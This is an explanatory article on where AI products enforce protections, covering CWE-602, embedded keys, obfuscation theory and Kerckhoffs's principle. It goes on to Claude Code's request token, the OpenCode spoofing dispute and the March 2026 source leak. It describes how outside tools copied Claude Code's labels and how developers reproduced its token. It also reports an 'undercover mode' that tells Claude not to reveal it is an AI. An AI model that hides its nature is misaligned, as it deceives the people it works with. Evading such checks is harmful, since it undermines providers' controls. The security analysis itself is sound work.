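# Client-side and server-side enforcement of protections in AI products

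## What a user can see and change in software that runs on their machine

A company can enforce protections in a software product on the client or on the server. The client is software that runs on a machine the user controls, such as a phone app, a web page or a command-line tool. The server is a machine the company controls, which the client reaches over a network. Most AI products have both. The model usually runs on a server, and the interface runs on the user's laptop or phone. The company can put a usage limit, a secret key or a content filter in either part.

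Where a protection runs matters because the user controls the client machine. The trust boundary is the line past which a company can no longer rely on its code running unread and unchanged. A check, secret or filter whose code or data ships to users is an embedded defence, and it is beyond this boundary. Anyone who has the program can study the defence by reverse engineering, which means working out how a program operates from the form in which the company shipped it.

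### A limit of twenty images

Suppose a company offers an app that generates images from text descriptions and allows each user 20 free images a day. In the first version, the app keeps the count on the phone and shows a pricing page after the twentieth image. The server generates whatever the app requests without checking the count.

The user then controls everything that enforces the limit. The count is stored on the phone, so anyone who controls the phone can reset it to zero. They can also change or remove the instruction that compares the count with 20. Or they can bypass the app, because the server would also respond to another program that sent the same messages without counting them. Most customers will do none of this, but if one of them publishes an altered version of the app, the others can use it without any skill.

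In the second version, the server keeps the count. Each request includes proof of which account sent it, and the server draws another image only if that account has received fewer than 20 today. The user can still change the app's display from "3 left" to "3,000 left", but this has no effect on the server's count. The user can no longer change the limit itself but can still look for ways around it, such as opening a second account, which works because the server counts images by account and has no way to count them by person.

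A server has to send customers the answers they asked for, and a large enough collection of those answers can be used to train another model. This technique, called distillation, lets a weaker model learn from a stronger one without access to the stronger model's code or weights.

### CWE-602

The first version of the image app has a weakness that MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues as number 602 in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the recurring mistakes behind software vulnerabilities. *CWE-602*, "client-side enforcement of server-side security", describes a product with a server that "relies on the client to implement a mechanism" whose purpose is to protect the server. A prompt that asks for confirmation before an app deletes the user's files protects the user rather than the server, so running it on the user's machine is not a weakness of this kind.

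In MITRE's example, a server accepts one command that logs a user in and another that changes a user's address. The client sends the second only after the first has succeeded. The server's programmers assumed that this order always holds, so the server does not check that the sender has logged in before it changes an address. A modified client can therefore skip the login and send only the address change. The attack works even if the login code has no flaws, which is why MITRE traces the weakness to a product's design and calls it fundamental.

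People still make this old mistake. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, links 285 reported vulnerabilities to CWE-602. One from April 2025 concerns InQuizitive, quiz software from the publisher W. W. Norton. Its only access control was in the client, so students could write any quiz results they liked into the publisher's records. Another, from October 2025, concerns WorkExaminer Professional, a product for monitoring computer users. The login check ran in the administrator's console, which is a client. An attacker who bypassed the check gained administrative access to the server, including everyone's recorded screenshots and keystrokes. The count of 285 covers only flaws that somebody found, reported and labelled, so it is a poor guide to how common the mistake is.

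MITRE recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client performs. An attacker can alter a value after the client has checked it, or remove the check, but the server's copy of the check catches both.

The client's copy still has some modest uses. It gives honest users immediate feedback about mistakes and saves the server some work on accidental errors, though MITRE describes the saving as typically small. It can also help to detect intruders. If the server receives input that the genuine client would have rejected, somebody has probably changed the client. This signal is useful but catches only careless attackers, since one who has read the client's code knows which inputs would look wrong.

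When a server must trust its clients to some degree, MITRE recommends integrity checks and strong authentication. A company that wants its server to respond only to its own app may therefore consider putting a key in the app.

### A key inside the program

The scheme goes like this. The app takes the message *m* that it is about to send, combines it with a secret key *k* using some function *f*, and attaches the result as a token:

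*t* = *f*(*k*, *m*)

The server also has *k*. It computes *f*(*k*, *m*) and accepts the message if the result matches the token. With a well-chosen *f*, a person without *k* cannot produce the right token for a new message, even after seeing many valid pairs of message and token. This works well against a stranger who has only watched the network.

If the app computes the token *t* on its own, the shipped program must contain both the function *f* and the key *k*. Unlike the stranger, the user has that program and can compute *t* for any message they choose. A longer key or a stronger function does not prevent this. The user does not even have to find *k*, because they can use the program to compute tokens with it wherever it is hidden.

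A valid token shows that the sender had the program or something derived from it, but not that the program was unmodified. A company can give each account a different key, which lets it revoke one key without affecting other customers. Like a password, such a key identifies the customer but carries no information about the software the customer is running.

A digital signature avoids the problem by using a private key *s* to make signatures and a public key *p* that can only check them. The server computes σ = Sign(*s*, *m*) and sends *m* and σ to the client, which computes Verify(*p*, *m*, σ) and gets yes or no. The cryptographer Boaz Barak, in an essay on what security definitions are for, gives the standard requirement that an attacker who obtains signatures on many messages of her choice cannot forge one for any new message. Reading the whole client doesn't help her forge one, because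 it contains *p* but not *s*.

Suppose the image company's server signs the statement "account 52 has paid until 31 December". The user cannot change the date without invalidating the signature, but they can delete the Verify step from their own copy of the app. If only the app acts on the statement, deleting that step removes the protection. If the app has to send the statement back to the server, which verifies it before drawing anything, deleting the app's step does not affect the protection.

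The signature in this example proves that a message came from the server. For the client to prove its identity the same way, the user's machine would have to hold a private key, which would bring back the embedded-key problem. Hardware attestation is meant to avoid this by keeping the key in a chip that never releases it.

### What compressing, compiling and obfuscating remove

Companies rarely ship code as their programmers wrote it, and it is easy to mistake an unreadable file for a safe one. Take one line from the first version of the image app, with a comment above it explaining the free limit:

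`if (imagesToday >= 20) showPricePage()`

Developers routinely compress JavaScript, the language of web pages, because smaller files load faster. Compression removes comments, spacing and many of the names the programmer chose, leaving something like `if(a>=20)b()`. The logic, the number 20 and the wording of the price page remain intact. Developers often also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. Anyone who obtains a complete source map can recover the original code, including its comments.

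Compiling translates a program into instructions for a processor. The line above becomes an instruction that compares a stored value with 20 and another that jumps elsewhere depending on the result. Comments disappear, along with most names and the visible arrangement of loops and conditions. Text strings usually survive, as do the names of many operating-system functions the program uses. A decompiler, a tool that reverses the translation, can rebuild approximate source code with made-up names. *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) remarks that compiling "can be viewed as a form of obfuscation". That is a fair description, although compiler designers mostly aim for speed and concealment is a by-product.

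Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it is harder to read but behaves the same. In an app that shows a price page after 20 requests, an obfuscator might calculate the number 20 from other numbers while the program runs, store the page's text in scrambled form, and surround the comparison that checks the limit with branches that never affect anything. To keep working, the app must still take a different path on the twenty-first request and send messages that the server accepts. A person who watches the program run can observe this behaviour however the file looks.

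Obfuscation slows down anyone reading the code, and how much is an empirical question. The evidence on hidden keys is discouraging for defenders. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) describes a 2021 contest in white-box cryptography, which hides a key inside a program that the attacker can inspect completely. Entrants submitted 97 obfuscated programs, and attackers broke every one before the contest ended. A contest attracts skilled and eager attackers. An obscure app may never face any, but a popular AI product seems closer to the contest.

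### What theory permits

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) gave the first general answer to whether a cleverer obfuscator could do better. It starts by defining an ideal called the "virtual black box". An obfuscator O meets this standard if anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program O(*P*) is something they could also efficiently compute by feeding inputs to *P* and looking at its outputs. Having the obfuscated program would then be no more useful to an attacker than having a connection to a server running it.

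"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" proves that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that having its text reveals no more than running it. The main argument uses two programs that share two long random strings, *a* and *b*. Program *C* returns *b* if its input is *a*, and returns 0 for every other input. Program *D* takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only send inputs to *C* and *D* would have to guess *a* to tell *C* from a program that always returns 0. Someone who has the text of *C*, however scrambled, can tell them apart by giving that text to *D*, which returns 1 for *C* and 0 for the other program. Scrambling can't prevent this, because *D*'s result depends only on what *C* does. The full proof combines the two programs into one and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which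 are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

This theorem is narrower than people often claim. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) stresses that some programs may still meet the black-box standard, and Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample "somewhat contrived". *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) names point functions among the known cases that meet the standard. These functions accept one secret input and reject all others, as a password check does.

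The results are worse for the token *t* = *f*(*k*, *m*). A natural choice for *f* is a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Barak and colleagues also constructed pseudorandom functions, signature schemes and encryption schemes that are secure in ordinary use, but whose key anyone can compute from any program that contains it. Those constructions were contrived too, but *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) covers ordinary pseudorandom functions. It shows that if a weaker kind of obfuscation exists for all circuits, no obfuscator can meet the black-box standard for any family of pseudorandom functions once the attacker may hold certain extra information. This rules out a general guarantee, but does not by itself provide a way to extract the key from a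 particular app. Even a perfect black box would not protect the token scheme, because the user could still run it to make tokens.

The weaker kind is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It requires that no efficient procedure can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. For instance, (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² and 4*xy* compute the same function. If the programmer pads the two programs to equal length, iO hides which formula the programmer started from. It does not directly guarantee that a particular number such as *k* stays hidden. If every program of that size for the same function reveals *k*, the obfuscated one does too.

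For years nobody knew whether iO was possible. The first candidate construction came in 2013, followed by repeated attacks and repairs. Jain and colleagues then built a version whose security rests on three well-studied assumptions. This settled the main doubt about whether iO was possible, but not whether it could run at a usable speed.

As of mid-2026, nobody could protect ordinary software with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, write that iO "remains far from practical". Their method cuts the estimated running time of one stage by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, but another stage still accounts for most of the computation. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, described a partial implementation that hid only a hard-coded key rather than the whole program, with settings that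 might be "too optimistic" about security. PSE, a research group within the Ethereum Foundation, scheduled inputs of 64 bits, or about eight characters of text, for the third quarter of 2026 in its roadmap *Machina iO* (2026). Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, designed circuits for a quantum signature scheme whose security depends on obfuscation, but left the obfuscation out because its overhead was too large. A company shipping an app can use only heuristic obfuscation, which failed in all 97 cases.

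### Designs that assume the enemy has the machine

Military cryptographers had the same problem with codebooks. Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 paper *La cryptographie militaire* lists six requirements for army ciphers. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs was referring to the tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices that an army has to hand out, not to the key. Too many people would carry these things, and any engagement could compromise them. An app on a million phones is exposed in the same way, except that the company itself gives the software to potential attackers.

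Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that correspondents can change the key whenever they like. This is now called rotation, which means replacing a secret or a rule on a schedule or after somebody exposes it. Kerckhoffs disagreed with some officers of his time who concluded that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours, since orders go stale and keys can change. He argued that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read every other message under the same key, and that nobody should count on changing keys promptly in a long campaign. Much the same applies to a key embedded in software, which is compromised once one person reads it and stays compromised until the company ships a replacement.

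Petitcolas (2023) concludes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. On a web page that hosts the original article, Petitcolas notes that designers don't have to publish their method and need only treat it as public while they create it. The token scheme fails this test. Its designers call *k* a key, but they distribute it with the equipment, so they should have treated it as public, like Kerckhoffs's tables and dictionaries.

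Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles. One, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object, which is close to MITRE's remedy for CWE-602. Another is open design: "The mechanisms should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers". They should depend instead on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, so that reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that it is "simply not realistic" to keep any widely distributed system secret.

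Saltzer and Schroeder's principle opens with the sentence "The design should not be secret", which Shostack, in *Friday Star Wars*, calls "widely and loudly contested". In a footnote that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, for a computer security course, they report that critics, especially people used to military security, accept that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance but would still keep its design secret. These critics argue that secrecy can increase the burdens on an attacker, "especially the risk of detection". For software on the user's own machine, that risk mostly disappears, because a person can read a file on their own laptop for months without the company knowing.

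## Claude Code's request token, computed inside a compiled runtime

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It runs on a developer's computer, sends requests to one of Anthropic's Claude models on the company's servers, and edits files or runs commands based on the replies. In 2026 Anthropic added a short computed value, here called the request token, to these requests so that its servers could tell Claude Code from other programs. The token is a form of client attestation, which is evidence, sent with a request, that the request came from the company's own unmodified client.

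The function that computes the token is in the program that users download, so the scheme has the same basic weakness as a key stored in an app. Anthropic's main precaution was to put the function in compiled code, where it is harder to find.

### Two prices for the same model

A developer can pay for Claude by subscription or by use. A subscription costs a fixed amount each month and has usage limits. In August 2026, ChangeRadar's price-tracking page *Claude · Anthropic* listed the Pro plan at $20 a month and the Max plan from $100. A developer who pays by use reaches the model through the API, the interface for other companies' programs, and Anthropic charges for all the text the model reads or writes.

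Heavy users get far more from a subscription than the same money would buy through the API. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a programmer who thought a month of Claude Code could easily cost over $1,000 at API prices, compared with $200 for the largest Max plan. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a critical account by a daily user of Claude Code, puts the monthly API cost of agents running in loops at $1,000 to $5,800, or 5 to 29 times the subscription fee. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that works with Claude, estimated 15 to 30 times. These are all outside estimates based on Anthropic's list prices, which may be well above what it costs to run the model. Even the lowest estimate gives customers a strong reason to use a subscription wherever they can.

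OpenCode is a free and open-source coding agent that does much the same job as Claude Code but works with models from many companies. It let people log in with a Claude subscription, and it sent Anthropic's server the same identifying labels that Claude Code sends. These labels are plain text, so any program can copy them.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said Anthropic objected because unauthorized tools cause bugs and usage patterns that it cannot diagnose. VentureBeat adds that users then often blame the model. Many developers thought the real reason was cost. They compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Claude Code limits the rate of consumption, while other tools let an agent run all night. Both reasons may be true, but most of Anthropic's later changes concerned billing, which suggests that cost mattered a lot.

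### The dispute with OpenCode

On January 9, 2026, Anthropic's servers began refusing subscription logins from other companies' tools without warning. Users saw an error message that their credential was "only authorized for use with Claude Code". Shihipar then explained that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". A harness is the software around a model that gives it tasks and carries out its commands. Anthropic's abuse filters had also banned some customers by mistake. The company lifted all the known bans, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026).

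OpenAI publicly supported the use of outside tools and helped OpenCode quickly release a version that accepts ChatGPT subscriptions. An AI company can therefore sell subscriptions without blocking outside software.

In February, Anthropic updated its consumer terms to say explicitly that subscription logins were only for Claude Code and the Claude website. On March 19 it sent legal demands to OpenCode, whose maintainers removed the Claude login and the copied labels. *Why Anthropic Sent a Legal Request to OpenCode* (Bob, 2026), a post that favours a rival agent called gptme, reports that within hours other programmers published copies of OpenCode with the change reversed. At least three new plugins also restored the login.

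The legal demands changed the version of OpenCode that most people install, but they couldn't stop the code from circulating. OpenCode still contained the login and the copied labels ten weeks after the January block, so Anthropic's technical measures evidently hadn't made its maintainers give up.

On April 4, Anthropic announced that subscriptions no longer covered third-party tools. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit to soften the change. They could claim it until April 17 and spend it in other companies' products too, according to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026).

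### Placeholder, overwrite, check

Outsiders know how the request token works largely because a packaging mistake exposed Claude Code's source code in March 2026. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, an analysis of that code, explains the design and reproduces the comments Anthropic's programmers wrote about it.

Most of Claude Code is JavaScript. A JavaScript program needs a runtime, another program that executes it and handles tasks such as sending data over the network. Claude Code uses a runtime called Bun, which can combine itself and a JavaScript program into one executable file. Bun's network code is compiled, or native, code. Bun is open source, but Anthropic builds Claude Code with a private version of it, and the function that computes the token exists only in that version.

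The JavaScript layer assembles the whole request. At the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, it places a short attribution block with Claude Code's version number and a placeholder of five zeros. It then passes the request to Bun's native network code, which replaces the placeholder with a hash, a short value calculated from longer data. For example, `00000` might become `7c2e9`. The server checks this value to confirm that a real Claude Code client sent the request.

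The placeholder has a fixed length for convenience. A web request's length is specified in advance, and replacing five characters with five others doesn't change it. If the native code inserted a new field instead, it would have to rebuild the message.

The attribution block also holds a three-digit message fingerprint, which Claude Code computes from a fixed string in the program, the version number and part of the user's first message. The server can repeat the calculation, and a mismatch suggests that something altered the message between the user and Anthropic. The fingerprint covers only a small part of the conversation, so it can miss many changes.

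The March leak exposed the fingerprint's function in full because it was in the JavaScript layer. The token's function was in the private version of Bun, so the leaked source included only a placeholder for the token and a comment explaining what happened to the placeholder.

### What native code hides

A JavaScript program can replace many of its own functions while it runs. To see what an app sends, a developer can replace the function that sends requests with one that records each request before passing it on. Programmers call such a replacement a hook. If Claude Code computed the token in JavaScript, a hook at the last step would record the finished token, and another could monitor the function that made it.

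With Anthropic's design, the hook runs too early because it records the request when JavaScript passes it on, while the placeholder still contains zeros. A hook also can't intercept the computation, because no JavaScript function performs it.

The native code that computes the token also runs on the user's machine, so its instructions must be in the file that the user downloaded. *Reveree* (2026), a study of AI agents that do reverse engineering, summarises how professionals read such a file. They establish its format and rough structure, look through its text strings and the outside functions it uses, trace its control flow to find the parts that matter, and then recognise the algorithm. A program as large as Claude Code takes longer to search, but the analyst has to understand only a small part of it.

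AI agents can now do some of this work. *CREBench* (2026) tests them on compiled programs built around 48 standard encryption algorithms. Each program encrypts the agent's input with a secret key and accepts only the input that gives the right result. To find that input, the agent has to identify the algorithm and extract the key. The benchmark uses its own versions of the algorithms, which took about 100 hours to write and check, partly so that agents could not rely on code they had seen in training. A company that hides a function in native code relies on the work needed to read it, and agents are reducing how much of that work people have to do.

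The native design also has a disadvantage for Anthropic. It ties Claude Code to one runtime, because other runtimes don't contain the code that fills in the placeholder. This mattered until April 17, 2026, when, as Anthropic's *Changelog* records, the command-line tool switched from bundled JavaScript to a native binary. Before then, some genuine copies of Claude Code presumably ran on runtimes that could not compute the token. If so, refusing every request that lacked a valid token would have locked out some paying customers who were using the official program.

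### Guessing the token and computing it

The token has five hexadecimal digits, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 possible values, which is very few by cryptographic standards. A computer could try them all in well under a second if it had a way to test each one. Someone who doesn't know the function can test a guess only by sending it to the server. At one request per second, trying every value would take about 12 days. This would find the token for only one request, and the next request would need a different one. The server would also have received up to about a million wrong tokens from the same account.

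A random three-digit hexadecimal fingerprint has a 1 in 4,096 (16³) chance of being right, but the server can look at many requests together. A tool that sent 1,000 requests with random fingerprints would get an average of 0.24 right, whereas the real Claude Code would get all 1,000 right. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* therefore interprets the fingerprint as a tool for statistical detection, which can reveal accounts with an unusually high rate of mismatches.

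A guess at a value of *n* hexadecimal digits succeeds with probability 16⁻ⁿ, so five digits are enough to protect against guessing. A longer value would not stop a program that contains the function, because the program computes the correct value every time.

| Value | Digits | Chance that one guess is right | Chance for a program with the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message fingerprint | 3 | 1 in 4,096 | 100% |
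| Request token | 5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 100% |
| Imaginary longer token | 64 | about 1 in 10⁷⁷ | 100% |

Outside developers later reproduced the token, according to DevDay, a Korean site for programmers, which describes the scheme as security through obscurity.

Anthropic uses a stronger method for a different problem. Some business customers run Claude Code sessions on their own infrastructure, where Claude can call internal services such as a company database. Those services need to confirm that a request came from a Claude Code session and identify which user created the session. Each session therefore receives a digitally signed statement of its identity. Anthropic publishes the public keys used to check the signatures and periodically replaces the signing keys.

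Anthropic could not simply use the same method to protect its subscription prices. If a program on the user's machine can read the signed statement, a modified program can send it too. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this.

### A check that customers and Anthropic can turn off

Claude Code is designed so that a fault in a security mechanism doesn't stop customers from using the product. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* calls this the "fail-open principle." Anthropic can leave the placeholder out of a build, or turn off the whole attribution block remotely without releasing an update. Customers can also omit the block with a documented setting.

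The customer setting exists because the token interfered with caching. Many companies route their developers' requests through a gateway, a server that may record usage, control spending or choose between model providers. Model providers and some gateways save money with a prompt cache, which stores the processed beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins the same way. The token was near the beginning of the prompt and changed with every request, so a cache could reuse little or nothing.

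This problem didn't affect customers who connected directly to Anthropic, because Anthropic's server removes the attribution block before processing the prompt, but it could raise costs for customers using some other routes. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.179 to v2.1.181 Major Updates* (2026) reported in June that version 2.1.181 fixed the fault. Anthropic's documentation for gateway operators says the block now stays the same throughout a conversation when requests go through a custom address. Anthropic gave up a per-request value on those routes so that customers could keep their savings.

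The server requires identification in at least one case. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model judges actions in separate requests so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. These requests omit the rest of Claude Code's usual system prompt, so only the attribution block identifies them as coming from Claude Code. When customers turned the block off, Anthropic's API sometimes rejected these requests and the automatic mode stopped working. Since version 2.1.229, Claude Code has kept the block on these requests for most direct connections, even when the customer has turned it off for other requests.

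Anthropic's servers control access mainly through the customer's login, which they check whether or not a token is present. The token looks more like a label that helps Anthropic work out which product a request came from, and that would help explain these choices. According to the company's documentation, Anthropic and the cloud providers that offer Claude read the block "for attribution". The leaked client code doesn't show how the server treats a wrong token. The server might refuse the request, charge a different price or only record the mismatch.

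### Weak copy protection or a useful signal

Critics can fairly compare the token to digital rights management (DRM), the software that stops people from copying films or games they have bought. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* itself uses the term for this layer. Like a film player, which must contain whatever it needs to show the film, Claude Code must contain whatever it needs to compute the token, so one skilled person can extract the mechanism and share it. The design also fails Kerckhoffs's test, which requires a system to stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

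The more favourable view is that the token only has to discourage most imitators and give the server some information. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* suggests that the purpose may be "adversary selection rather than absolute defense", which means making imitation difficult enough that most people look for an easier target. Under this view, the client labels its requests and the server determines how to handle them. Other parts of Claude Code work the same way. For instance, the leaked version looked for signs that a request had passed through certain commercial gateways and recorded what it found without blocking anything.

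Several facts favour this second view. Reproducing the token takes reverse engineering, whereas copying a text label takes minutes, and Anthropic can change the function in a later version. A popular tool would have to keep up with such changes, and an open-source project would have to do so in public, where Anthropic's lawyers can read the code. Forging a hidden value is also much harder to explain as an accident than sending a familiar label. The OpenCode case fits this view, since its maintainers kept the Claude login through the technical block but removed it after legal demands.

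If the client were completely disclosed, the server would still check the token, but it would accept every token from an imitator that had the right function. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* therefore overstates the check's value in treating it as a last line of defence that would survive such disclosure. Anthropic could respond by changing the function, though it would then have to keep accepting tokens from the old one for a while or force customers to update. It could also watch for behaviour that doesn't look like Claude Code's, which doesn't require a token. The token plausibly deters some imitators, but how many is unknown without figures from Anthropic.

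### Enforcement in late 2026

Anthropic now relies on a mixture of contract terms, server-side controls and prices. Its *Legal and compliance* page, as of November 2026, prohibits outside developers from offering a Claude subscription login in their own applications or sending requests through their users' subscription credentials. A company that includes Claude Code in its product must leave the program unmodified, and its users may then sign in to it with their own subscriptions. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these restrictions without notice.

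The server doesn't always refuse an outside tool. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) describes logging in to Pi, another coding agent, with a Claude subscription in July. The login worked, but Pi warned that Anthropic would not count such use against the plan's limits and would bill it separately as "extra usage", at API prices, the same as without a subscription.

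Charging the API price removes most of the reason to use an outside tool with a subscription, and it does less harm than a block when the server misclassifies a request. It also gives the request token a commercial use, because an undetected imitation would still get the cheaper rate.

The rules are more generous for tools built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, which lets developers build agents with the machinery behind Claude Code. In May, Anthropic announced that from June 15 these tools would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* described this credit as a hard cap, with unused amounts expiring each month. But Anthropic paused the change on June 15. According to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), the SDK and third-party apps still drew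 on customers' ordinary subscription limits.

That notice seems to contradict the warning in Pi. The most likely explanation is that the notice refers to apps that run Anthropic's SDK or Claude Code underneath, whereas Pi contacts the server with its own software, but the notice doesn't make this distinction explicit. An update on October 7 added monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans but didn't change the subscription rule for the SDK.

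OpenCode has done well without the Claude login. In September 2026, it claimed on its page *The open source AI coding agent* that more than 16 million developers used it each month. The page advertised logins for ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot subscriptions, but not for Claude. OpenCode users can still choose Claude models, though Anthropic's rules require them to pay the API price.

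## Claude Code's decoy tools and the source leak of March 2026

Besides the request token, Claude Code's source contained two measures against distillation, in which other companies train their models on Claude's answers. One was meant to put false information into a rival's training data, and the other reduced how much of Claude's text a rival could collect. Outsiders learned about both on March 31, 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code.

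### Version 2.1.88

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Version 2.1.88 included a source map that Anthropic had not meant to release. A company's programmers use source maps to trace a crash to the line of original code that caused it. Some maps only link to the original files, but this one was 59.8 MB and contained the full text of about 2,000 files, according to *Claude Code's 59.8 MB Source Map Leak* (Sharma, 2026). It also pointed to a zip archive of the source on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*.

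Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file and posted about it on X. The post drew more than 30 million views, according to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code*. Within hours, people had copied the code to GitHub. The code contained about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

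Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny said that releases involved a few manual steps and that the team had done one incorrectly. InfoQ adds that Claude Code's runtime, Bun, produces source maps unless a developer turns them off. A list of the files allowed in the package would have kept the source map out.

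*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If the denial is correct, the normal safeguards failed to stop the file from being released. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

### The takedown of 8,100 repositories

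Anthropic withdrew the package and tried to remove the copies using the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to take down infringing material without first going to court. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, Anthropic's notice to GitHub named one repository (a project's collection of files) and nearly 100 forks (other users' copies of it). GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

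GitHub tried to prevent this kind of overreach in 2014, when *A Better DMCA Process* required copyright owners to investigate and name each fork, since a fork can differ a lot from its parent. But if a network has more than 100 repositories and the owner alleges that most of the forks infringe as much as the parent, GitHub may disable all of them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic made that allegation. GitHub had applied an earlier Anthropic notice, from March 2025, to a whole network of 438 repositories for the same reason (GitHub, 2025).

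This time the disabled repositories included forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which contained examples and documentation but nothing from the leak. One developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the agent. Cherny wrote that "this was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks within hours. The 8,100 in the title is the number of repositories affected, not the number of notices.

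The takedown came too late to contain the code. Overnight, the developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language. Jin published the result as Claw-Code, which was still online a month later. Jenkins, who writes for an intellectual-property blog, thinks the rewrite may count as a derivative work but doubts that copyright law fits the case. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and US law does not protect works that an AI creates entirely on its own.

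Even a takedown that removed every copy of the leaked code would have had a limited effect on Anthropic's defences. Copyright covers a program's text, so a notice can remove a copy of the code that requests decoys. People who have read that code still know the decoys exist.

### How the source map undid build-time removal

Anthropic makes two versions of Claude Code from the same source, one for its staff and one for the public. Suppose a programmer writes this line:

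`if (version === "staff") listUnreleasedModels()`

When Anthropic builds the public program, its build tool replaces `version` with the fixed value "public". The condition can then never be true, so the tool deletes the line. If nothing else uses the list of unreleased models, the tool deletes that too. This is called build-time removal, and it differs from an ordinary check, which would hide the list but leave it in the program.

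*Claude Code's Defense in Depth* counts 357 of these staff-only conditions in 165 files. It describes removal as far more reliable than a check on the user's machine. This is true of the program itself, because a user can change a check but can't recover code that the program never contained. Anthropic also had an automated step that searched the public program after each build for forbidden words, such as the codenames of unreleased models, and stopped the release if it found any.

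The source map undid this work because it contained the original files, including the lines the build tool had deleted. The search for forbidden words evidently did not cover the map, since readers found several model codenames in the leaked source.

"Undercover mode", one of the features that Anthropic had kept out of the public program, is for employees who use Claude Code on public open-source projects. It instructs Claude not to mention codenames, unreleased version numbers or the fact that it is an AI. Observers found it ironic that a packaging mistake had revealed a feature for preventing leaks. Readers of the leaked code also found finished features that Anthropic had not switched on. One, called Kairos, lets an agent keep working in the background while the user is away. Cherny said Anthropic was "on the fence" about releasing it.

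### What the shipped program already showed

Some programmers thought the word "leak" was an exaggeration. Savchenko, in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, points out that every npm user already had the whole program as a 13 MB JavaScript file. Anthropic had compressed the file but not obfuscated it. In 1.47 seconds, Savchenko's software extracted 147,992 pieces of text from it, including the system prompts and the descriptions of Claude's tools. Claude could explain what the compressed code did. Another developer, Geoffrey Huntley, had published a readable reconstruction made with AI months before the leak.

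Savchenko sells an obfuscation tool and so has a commercial reason to emphasise how readable ordinary JavaScript is. But the file was public, so anyone could check these claims. InfoQ quotes a commenter who made the same argument, saying that "anyone who really wanted that already had it."

InfoQ, however, called the original source "a qualitatively different level of exposure" because it included the programmers' naming, comments and file structure. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium accepted that an adversary could have learned much of this by reverse engineering, but said the leak made it much easier. Axios thought the leak mainly revealed Anthropic's product plans, since outsiders had already reverse-engineered the tool.

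These positions are compatible once the different kinds of material are separated.

| Material | In the program users already had | In the leaked source |
|---|---|---|
| Working logic of the public program | Yes, with shortened names | Yes, with original names |
| System prompts and tool descriptions | Yes, as plain text | Yes |
| Programmers' comments | No | Yes |
| Original file names and layout | No | Yes |
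| Staff-only code | No | Yes |
| Server code and model weights | No | No |

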